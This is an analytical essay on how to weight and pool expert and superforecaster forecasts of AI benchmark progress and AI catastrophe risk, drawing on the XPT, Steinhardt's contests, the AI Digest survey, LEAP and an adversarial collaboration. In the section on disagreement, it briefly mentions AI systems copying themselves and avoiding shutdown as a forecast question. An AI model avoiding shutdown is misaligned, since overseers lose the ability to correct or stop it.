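The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. In four stages, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the incentives rewarded people for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views on the largest risks, so the organisers couldn't use debate to decide which group deserved more weight.

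*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the institute has also reported 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The discrepancy matters little for a simple average of everyone, in which the experts would hold either 53% or 47% of the weight. The experts' backgrounds matter more, because they came from several fields and only some specialised in AI.

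The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved on individual accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between those groups.

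Individual participants did no better than two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. There is weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change algorithm, and none that it beat the trend algorithm. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster can do well on such questions without knowing much about the subject, so the overall scores are a poor measure of who understands AI.

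Both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute highlights four outcomes. Three are the best AI scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The first two columns of figures below show the probability that each group assigned to each outcome, and the other two show the probability from a weighted mean of the groups.

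| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Equal weights | Double weight on experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 15.4% | 17.4% |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% | 16.1% | 19.1% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 31.8% | 35.7% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 17.2% | 19.7% |

If the figures for the three benchmarks are the chances of a score at least as high as the real one, the experts' figures are less bad than they look. A score given a 25% chance should be reached or exceeded a quarter of the time. Over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures would average 50%. All four of the experts' figures are below 50%, and the superforecasters' highest is 20%.

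### What weights could and couldn't have fixed

The institute's summary of the results compares individuals, groups and medians but describes no weighted forecast. The table suggests that weighting the two groups differently would have made a modest difference. The pooled forecast's average probability for the four outcomes is 17% with equal weights, 20% with the experts' weight doubled, and 25% with the superforecasters left out.

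A weighted mean can't fall outside the range of the individual forecasts unless some weights are negative. To raise the average to 50%, the organiser would need a weight of 2.7 on the experts and −1.7 on the superforecasters, and nobody would have had a reason to choose those weights in 2022. A weighted median or a weighted average of log odds has the same limit. Extremizing can produce a forecast outside the range, but here it moves the average further from 50%, because raising the odds of a 17% forecast to the power of 1.5 lowers it to 9%.

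Forecasts also varied within each group. If some participants gave the outcomes much higher probabilities than their group did, an organiser who gave those participants more weight could have produced a combined forecast above 25%, but she would have had to know in advance who they were.

A little algebra shows how much weights can do about an error that everyone shares. Write each expert's error as b + uᵢ, where b is the same for everyone and the uᵢ are independent, average zero and have variance σ². The expected squared error of the weighted mean is then

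b² + σ²Σwᵢ².

Since Σwᵢ² is one divided by the effective number of experts, the second term, which comes from individual errors, is small for a large panel with equal weights. The first term, the square of the shared error, doesn't depend on the weights. Suppose 80 experts forecast a benchmark score, they share a tendency to be 20 points too low, and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 15 points. With equal weights, the expected squared error is 400 + 225/80 = 402.8. Removing every individual error would only reduce it to 400.

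Weights can help more when one group's shared error is smaller than another's, as the AI experts' was. But the organiser benefits only if the same group is less biased next time, and four outcomes are weak evidence of that. If two traders had started with equal money and bet on the four outcomes under the Kelly rule, one using the experts' probabilities and the other using the superforecasters', the first would have ended with 98% of their combined money. Each outcome multiplies the ratio of the traders' wealth by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it.

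That weight would be reasonable if the four surprises were unrelated. However, all four largely reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, and two of them are about mathematics. If they amount to one surprise of average size, the trader's share should be only 74%. Even that figure assumes that one of the two sets of probabilities is right, when both were probably too low.

The tournament's climate questions are a warning against turning this into a general rule. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Doubling the experts' weight would have made both pooled forecasts worse. In both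 fields the specialists expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which turned out to be the better guess for AI and the worse one for climate technology. (The specialists in the two fields were presumably mostly different people.)

The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given that outcome only about 1.09 times as much probability as the experts did, so it would hardly count as evidence for either group.

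### Steinhardt's benchmark contests

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt began testing forecasts of AI progress the year before the XPT. In August 2021 his research group at Berkeley started a contest to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. The group recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, and offered $5,000 in prizes for each question.

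Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, compared the first year's forecasts with the results. On MATH, the best system scored 6.9% when the forecasts were made. The forecasters predicted 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, they predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected at recognising actions in videos, but somewhat slower at recognising images altered to fool the system.

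Some of the error on the MATH question was bad luck, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the question resolved. If the deadline had been one day earlier, everyone's forecasts on that question would have looked much better. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter on some questions.

Better forecasters also underestimated progress on MATH. Eli Lifland of Samotsvety had published his own forecast, and the actual result was even less likely under his forecast than under the Hypermind group's. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score, using software that allowed any distribution. The team gave roughly a 25% chance that the score would be above 50.3% by then, and AI systems reached that level four years early. Epoch AI's staff later gave Samotsvety the largest weight among judgment-based forecasts of transformative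 AI.

Greater exposure to AI research might not have helped either. Steinhardt, who works in the field, had thought the Hypermind forecasts for MATH were too high. He suspected that the median machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the forecasters, but he had no registered forecasts from researchers to test this. At least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because the problems were so far beyond any AI system.

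In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for MATH and MMLU in June 2023. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions, so he was close on both. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but badly underestimated MMLU again, although their forecasts closed a month later than the others and they could have read Steinhardt's. The open, unselected crowd on Metaculus therefore beat Hypermind's paid forecasters, but two benchmarks are too few to show that such a crowd would usually do so.

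Steinhardt also tried to judge the XPT participants' forecasts of the 2024 scores before those questions resolved, using Metaculus's newer forecasts in place of the outcomes. A result should exceed a forecaster's 95th percentile only 5% of the time. Metaculus gave the MMLU score a 50% chance of exceeding the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance of exceeding the experts'. For MATH, the chances were 25% and 15%. He concluded that the AI experts had done better than the superforecasters, and the two groups ranked in the same order once the XPT questions resolved.

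The superforecasters went wrong partly because they missed some news. In the tournament's first stage, their 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was only 55%, although Google's Minerva model raised the record to 50% at about the time these forecasts were due. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better simply because they heard about Minerva in time. An exposure score could identify people with this kind of short-lived advantage.

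In a comment on Steinhardt's post, a participant in both the XPT and the Hypermind contest wrote that they had stayed out of the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's MMLU result many months before the public did. That result resolved Steinhardt's 2023 question. Weighting people by exposure would have given this participant a high weight on the question, but they submitted no forecast for it.

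*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes from Steinhardt's results that machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, but the evidence for this is thin. Steinhardt based his impression of experts in the first year on informal conversations, while in the second year experts made formal forecasts and had a small financial incentive to be accurate. He thinks the extra effort probably explains some of the difference, and that experts who volunteer to forecast may also be better than most. Neither explanation implies that the same people learned from their mistakes.

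### AI Digest's survey for 2025

Three years later, a different group of forecasters predicted benchmark results much better. AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 in which 421 people forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey and its forecasts. Epoch AI later compared the forecasts with the results.

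Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but most of them had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. A panel of economists or superforecasters would probably have been quite different.

They could also give 80% ranges, which should contain the result four times out of five. Between 111 and 149 people gave a valid range for each quantity.

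| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; an engineer's reference solution scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer-use tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
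| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The average of the last column is 77%, so the ranges were about as wide as they should have been. But many people missed the same results. For example, actual revenue fell outside 42% of the ranges, and the median forecast was barely half the actual figure.

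An organiser might have tried to correct for the errors of 2022 by adding 11 points, the size of the Hypermind group's first error on MMLU, to the forecasts of the four percentage scores. This would have improved the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld but worsened those for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, and the average error would have fallen only from 10.1 points to 9.8. Such a correction can remove an error that forecasters share, which weighting can't, but only if the error stays the same. This one had become smaller and less consistent.

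The FrontierMath forecasts also show that a simple pool can be right by luck. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24% on the benchmark, against a previous record of 2%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% too high. Pooled together, the forecasts gave 40%, which was almost exactly right. Giving more weight to recent forecasts, as Metaculus does, would have made the pooled forecast worse here, although it would normally be sensible after such news.

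Epoch AI compared the forecasts of people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those of people who expected it later. On the AI benchmarks, where higher scores were better, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second 0.059. This difference is tiny given that individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, and it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39), so it gives little reason to weight either group more heavily. Binksmith and colleagues also plotted forecasts by experience and by views on AI risk, but Epoch AI's analysis doesn't include scores for those groups or test a weighted forecast.

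Ajeya Cotra, whose computing-power model received half of the weight in Epoch AI's timelines review, came third on the leaderboard. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she judged that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue, which she had expected to reach about $17 billion. If the organisers had given her forecast all of the weight, the error on revenue would have been $13.4 billion instead of $14.4 billion, but they couldn't have known in January 2025 that she would come third.

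In April 2025, Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. Lifland's colleagues had studied the subject in more depth than almost any survey respondent, but they too overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. AI 2027 forecast a best score of 85% by mid-2025, and the actual best score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. That error was larger than the survey median's, though the two forecasts were for different dates.

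### Errors that came from the organisers

Some of the shared errors in the AI Digest survey probably came from the survey itself. Respondents read that the three companies' annualised revenue was $4.7 billion, but the figure for OpenAI was from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of the year. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times from the published starting point. The same growth from $6.4 billion gives $21.8 billion, which would have closed about 40% of the gap. (The rest of the error was about growth itself, as revenue rose roughly 4.8 times in a year.)

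The Cybench forecast had a similar problem. The survey gave the best score as 35%, because its organisers didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. If everyone had started ten points higher and expected the same improvement, the median would have been 72%, which would have halved the error. Weighting respondents by track record or exposure would help with an outdated starting figure only if some of them knew the newer one. Organisers can help the whole panel by checking the background figures just before the survey opens and updating them when new results come out.

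Organisers also decide what counts as the outcome, which affects the track records they might later use to set weights. Survey respondents predicted whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models in four areas. OpenAI then replaced its rating system in April 2025. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would resolve as ambiguous, because the new system tracks those risks differently. Epoch AI nevertheless counted it as a "yes" in its final table, reasoning that a later model seems to have met the old standard.

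The median respondent had given that event a 30% chance, compared with 60% and 65% for two other increases that also happened. Nobody could resolve the question about persuasion, because OpenAI had stopped rating it. Across the three resolved questions, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Without the disputed question, the score is 0.14. With so few questions, a decision about one disputed question could determine which respondents look skilled enough to deserve extra weight.

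### Early evidence from LEAP

LEAP is too new for many of its forecasts to have resolved. Its clearest early error is on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard). The median expert forecast a score of 14% for 2026, but GPT-5.2 soon scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute takes this as a sign that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, and notes that XPT participants also underestimated it.

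The size of the error is uncertain because the score is based on only 15 problems. If these were a random sample from a large supply of similar problems, a 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's true success rate would run from about 12% to 62%, which includes the median forecast. According to a reader's comment under the institute's post, the four best earlier models had each solved one of the problems, and together they had solved three different ones. The median forecast was still far off under the question's rules, which count the highest score a system achieves, regardless of luck.

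It is harder to say whether weights would have reduced the error. When LEAP's experts and superforecasters disagree, the experts usually expect more progress, so giving them extra weight would tend to move forecasts upward, in the right direction. But even the median expert's forecast was too low here. Individuals with unusually high forecasts are better candidates for extra weight. The institute says it wants to find out who was most accurate on questions like this one and what they believe about other topics, but it doesn't appear to have published individual accuracy scores or a weighted LEAP forecast yet.

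In Wave 8, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked panelists to forecast near-term progress on METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks an AI system can complete by how long they would take a human expert. No scores for these forecasts seem to be available yet. Cotra's experience suggests that the measure is hard to predict even for people who know it well. She forecast the 2026 time horizon on 14 January. Within weeks, when she was working at METR, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative. She had ranked high in the 2025 survey, so if other experts made the same error, giving more weight to high-ranking forecasters wouldn't correct it.

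She had more trouble scoring another of her 2026 predictions, that AI systems wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, she says she decided in the middle of the year that this had turned out wrong, and then found the evidence more ambiguous than she had assumed. An organiser who set weights then might have penalised her for a prediction that hadn't clearly failed.

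*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published in April 2026, still lists the accuracy of different kinds of forecaster on near-term AI questions as a research gap, and recommends tournaments with questions that resolve within 6 to 24 months. AI Digest's next survey could help fill this gap. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to predict this year's benchmark scores, revenues and public opinion, among other things. If enough people answered both the 2025 and 2026 surveys, and the organisers can match their answers, each returning respondent has a score on up to ten questions from 2025. The organisers could use those scores to weight the 2026 forecasts before the outcomes are known, and compare the weighted forecasts with the plain median early in 2027.

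## Forecasts of AI risk that cannot yet be checked

Most forecasts of catastrophe from AI won't resolve for decades, so organisers can't yet tell which experts are good at making them. Experts also disagree far more about catastrophe than about benchmark scores, and their forecasts sometimes differ by a factor of more than a hundred. When forecasts differ that much, the combined forecast depends largely on the weights and the pooling rule.

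### Pooling two groups far apart

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration in which 22 people who disagreed about AI spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 trying to work out why. Eleven participants were sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The other eleven were specialists concerned about AI, recommended by members of the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse.

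The median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they had heard during the project.

The table treats each group as one forecaster who gave its final median.

| Weights | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Three to one for the sceptics | 5.1% | 0.45% |
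| Equal | 10% | 1.7% |
| Three to one for the concerned group | 15% | 6.2% |

The highest figure is 33 times the lowest. With equal weights, changing the pooling rule alone changes the result by a factor of six. The mean depends almost entirely on the concerned group's forecast of 20%, which contributes 10 percentage points however small the sceptics' forecast is. If the sceptics had said 0.012%, the mean would still be 10%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall to 0.5%.

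These differences could affect decisions. If a safety measure is worth its cost only when the risk is above 3%, the mean justifies it under all three sets of weights, but the geometric mean of odds justifies it only if the concerned group gets more weight. The median is no safer on a panel split this evenly, because if everyone gave their group's final median, one extra sceptic would cut the panel's median from 10% to 0.12%.

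The mean suits a reader who thinks only one group understands the problem but can't tell which. Averaging log odds makes more sense if both groups understand the problem and each errs in its own direction. Neither result estimates what experts in general believe, because Rosenberg and colleagues recruited people for their disagreement and chose equal numbers from each side.

An organiser could also give a range instead of a single number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance, not randomness, and illustrates this with a die. One of its six sides certainly has a star, three others might have one, and two don't, so the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. CSET suggests reporting both the lower and upper figures. For the two groups, a range from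 0.12% to 20% would show their disagreement, but it wouldn't help anyone whose decision depends on whether the risk is above 3%.

### Why the disagreement persisted

A lack of effort doesn't explain the gap. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and the institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader pointed out in a comment under the institute's post that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out the first claim in the concerned group's own summary, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

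Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much of the disagreement either. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would close an average of only 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

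This is a problem for setting weights with seed questions. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities are easy to ask about and resolve quickly, but they turned out to be weak cruxes. An organiser could learn who forecasts them best without learning much about whose view of catastrophe is right.

The groups agreed more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the sceptics' median date for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. The mean and the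 geometric mean of odds both give a combined forecast of 35%. Giving either group three times the weight of the other would move the mean by only 2.5 percentage points. Part of the agreement comes from the broader definition of a bad outcome, so the two groups don't simply expect the same catastrophe at different times.

The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones extinct. The sceptics also gave less weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. Another reader's comment suggests that the concerned group may not favour such arguments in general, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen.

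If the gap comes from different worldviews, that is a reason to prefer the mean, because each group has already heard the other's evidence. The sceptics' 0.12% should also already allow for the possibility that the other side is right. Evidently they think that possibility is remote, or that the risk by 2100 would not be high even then.

Rosenberg and Karger's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) is the peer-reviewed version of the study. Its result isn't unusual for an adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026), based on surveys and interviews with 29 scholars from 13 such projects, found that the most common outcome was a deeper understanding of the problem rather than a clear winner. All 29 had completed their projects, so the sample leaves out any that were not completed.

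### Risk estimates in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT, held the year before, found a smaller but still large gap between AI experts and superforecasters. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the results with the institute, gives these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. "Catastrophe" means AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years, and "extinction" includes any fall in the population below 5,000.

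| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

"Equal weighting" has two meanings here. The mean of the two groups' medians for extinction by 2100 is 1.0% if every person counts equally, which gives the superforecasters three quarters of the weight, and 1.7% if the two groups count equally. The experts' median is also imprecise. Grace and colleagues cite a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for it. They also report medians of 2% for specialists in nuclear and biological risks and 4.75% for people who study existential risk in general, so the result depends on which specialists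 count as experts.

Different expectations about when AGI will arrive account for some of the gap. After the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The median rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters'.

Reaching 2100 without an AI catastrophe would provide little evidence about whether the experts or the superforecasters were right. Suppose an observer thinks each group is equally likely to have the right probabilities. If AI causes no catastrophe by 2030, she should raise her confidence in the superforecasters from 50% to only 50.1%, because both groups thought this outcome almost certain. If there is still no catastrophe by 2100, she should raise it to 0.979 / (0.979 + 0.88) = 53%. A catastrophe would be stronger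 evidence, raising her confidence in the experts to 85%, but that evidence would come too late for the forecast to be useful. A prediction market can't solve this problem for extinction, because traders who bet on it could never collect.

Some decisions don't require a combined probability. When participants divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce different risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. They differed on how to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world that spent nothing on these risks. After the tournament, superforecasters gave more of that money to nuclear risk than to AI.

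### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

If forecasters who are accurate on short-run questions had systematically different views on extinction from less accurate forecasters, organisers could use those views as a guide. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for this pattern using the 38 XPT questions that had resolved. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

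Weighting these participants by accuracy would therefore barely change the combined risk forecast, because weights that don't correlate with the forecasts leave the average unchanged. With 169 participants, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation between about -0.15 and 0.15. If the true correlation is 0.15, the weights have a standard deviation of half their average, and participants' log odds have a standard deviation of 3, weighting would multiply the pooled odds by e^(0.15 × 0.5 × 3) = 1.25. That would raise a forecast of 1.7% to 2.1%. Switching from averaging log odds to averaging probabilities had a much larger effect on the adversarial collaboration's forecasts.

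The result also weakens a popular argument for siding with the sceptics. Another reader of the institute's post on the adversarial collaboration argues that a complicated argument is probably wrong if it fails to move smart people with good predictive records. If the sceptics were right and a good record were a sign of sound judgment about AI risk, the more accurate XPT participants should have tended to give lower estimates, but they did not. The reader's other argument, which doesn't depend on track records, is that people who work on AI safety have more reason to be biased, since they would be among the most important people in history if they were right.

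However, 38 questions are a weak test. Scores on them partly reflect luck, which makes real relationships look weaker. If luck accounts for half of the variance in scores, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and risk estimates would appear as 0.14. Many of the questions also concerned renewable energy, carbon capture and weapons, so they only partly measure skill at forecasting AI. Participants made these forecasts at most about three years ahead, whereas the risk estimates run to 2100.

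A lack of correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their risk estimates doesn't prove that accuracy is irrelevant. Accurate forecasters might all put a risk at about 2%, while inaccurate ones give anything from 0.02% to 20%, with the same median. Accuracy would then not predict whether someone's estimate is high or low, but the accurate forecasters would still deserve more weight because their errors are smaller. Researchers could check whether XPT participants fit this pattern by comparing how widely estimates vary among the most and least accurate participants.

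Organisers could instead set the weights using only the AI questions, on which the experts did better than the superforecasters. If the four surprising AI results count as one surprise, as in the earlier calculation, the experts get 74% of the weight and the mean forecast of extinction by 2100 rises from 1.7% to 2.3%. This assumes that people who were less wrong about mathematics benchmarks are also less wrong about extinction. The questions from the XPT and the adversarial collaboration that resolve in 2030 will test forecasts over seven or eight years, but the institute itself asks how much being right about 2030 should increase trust in a group's estimates for 2100.

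### Respondents who have thought more about the subject

Without outcomes to check forecasts against, an organiser might give more weight to people who know the subject well. Grace and colleagues report that in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question gave a median probability of 9% to AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Those who had thought "little" or "very little" gave 5%. Counting only the first group would almost double the survey's headline estimate.

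The choice between median and mean makes a larger difference. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered one version of the question, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority with high estimates pulls up the mean, as the concerned group did in the adversarial collaboration.

Grace and colleagues make another comparison, which appears to show a much stronger effect of thought but is unreliable. They report that 71% of researchers who had thought a lot gave "extremely bad" long-run outcomes a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But elsewhere in the same appendix, the median answer to that question among people who had thought more is 5%. If both comparisons use the same groups, at least one must be wrong, because a group in which 71% answered above 10% can't have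 a median of 5%.

Other measures of experience would leave the headline figure unchanged or lower it. Researchers in industry and academia both had a median of 5% for extinction. Of all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, compared with 48% of those who had worked in their field for 20 years or more. An organiser could describe either years of experience or thought about the subject as a measure of expertise, but weighting by the first would make the panel look slightly less worried and weighting by the second would make it look more worried.

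It is also unclear whether thinking about AI's effects makes people more concerned. Grace and colleagues note that people may think a lot about these effects because they already worry about them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) similarly reports that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. This could be because the arguments for concern persuade people who study them, or because people who find them unconvincing soon stop reading.

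Selection can be much stronger when people choose whether to attend an event. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5% on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety*, which is about a survey of people at a summit on existential security, argued that selection also affects professionals, because people who think AGI is far away are less likely to work on AI safety and therefore less likely to be at the summit.

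### Scoring without outcomes

Some scoring methods replace the missing outcome with other people's answers. The XPT used one of them, reciprocal scoring, for forecasts beyond 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of other experts and superforecasters, scoring higher the closer their predictions were. The method relies on people expecting others to reason carefully. If they do, the best way to predict a group's median may be to work out the right answer.

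Superforecasters scored better than experts, and in both groups people with higher scores gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters (16 people) had a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts (only five people) had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. If an organiser kept only the top fifth of each group and averaged the two medians, the forecast would fall from 1.7% to 0.16%.

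Hadshar says there is some evidence that people who do well on reciprocal questions, which ask them to predict other people's forecasts, are also more accurate on short-range questions. Nobody knows whether this extends to long-range forecasts. In the XPT, superforecasters beat experts on reciprocal questions only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts with one another, so they may have scored well because they knew their colleagues. Reciprocal scores and short-run accuracy are both possible substitutes for a long-run track record, but weighting by one would produce different forecasts from weighting by the other, because better reciprocal scores went with lower risk estimates and better short-run accuracy did not.

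The adversarial collaboration is the clearest example of how predicting opinions differs from predicting events. By the end, the sceptics put the risk at 0.12% and the concerned group put it at 20%. A member of either group could have predicted the other group's figure exactly and earned a perfect reciprocal score, even though at least one group must be badly wrong about the risk.

The economist Drazen Prelec proposed another method, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. Each person chooses an answer and predicts what share of the others will choose each one. The score for an answer is

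ln(actual share who chose it / predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. (People also earn points for predicting the shares well.) Suppose 40% of a panel say that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is above 5%, and everyone had predicted 25%. People who gave that answer score ln(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47. The majority score ln(0.60 / 0.75) = −0.22.

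The method therefore rewards answers that are more common than people expected. It encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high will usually think that view is more common than her colleagues think it is, so she expects an honest answer to score best. The proof requires a large group whose members start from the same assumptions and differ only in the evidence they have seen, which poorly describes the two groups in the adversarial collaboration. The method can also reward a popular mistake, such as a false belief shared by employees of several AI companies, if outsiders underestimate how common it is.

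Peer prediction scores one person's answer by how well it predicts another's. Suppose two experts, Ana and Ben, read the same safety report and judge a system "dangerous" or "safe". From experience, the organiser knows that the second expert calls a system dangerous 70% of the time when the first finds it dangerous, and 20% of the time when the first finds it safe. When Ana answers "dangerous", the organiser records a 70% forecast that Ben will say the same, and penalises her by that forecast's Brier score. If she thinks the system is dangerous and Ben is honest, she expects a penalty of 0.21 for answering "dangerous" and 0.46 for answering "safe".

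But if the experts agree in advance always to answer "safe", Ana's answer becomes a 20% forecast of something that never happens, and her penalty is only 0.04. She scores better than she would by being honest, and neither expert has to read the report. Designers of these methods have tried to reduce the benefit of such collusion, but none of the methods can detect an error that everyone makes honestly. For example, both XPT groups gave AI little chance of reaching gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Someone who predicted their forecasts exactly would have had an excellent reciprocal score, even though AI did reach that level.

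### LEAP's risk forecasts in mid-2026

LEAP's Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, provides a more recent forecast that counts every expert equally. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, using the same death threshold as the XPT. Panelists gave one answer assuming slow AI progress to 2030 and another assuming rapid progress. The forecast in each case is the median expert's answer.

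| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

LEAP's median expert gave 2% if progress is slow, close to the XPT superforecasters' estimate from 2022, and 10% if it is rapid, close to the XPT experts' estimate. But LEAP's panel includes many economists and policy specialists, while the XPT experts' figure comes only from specialists in AI. LEAP's experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. The median expert attributed about two thirds of that risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

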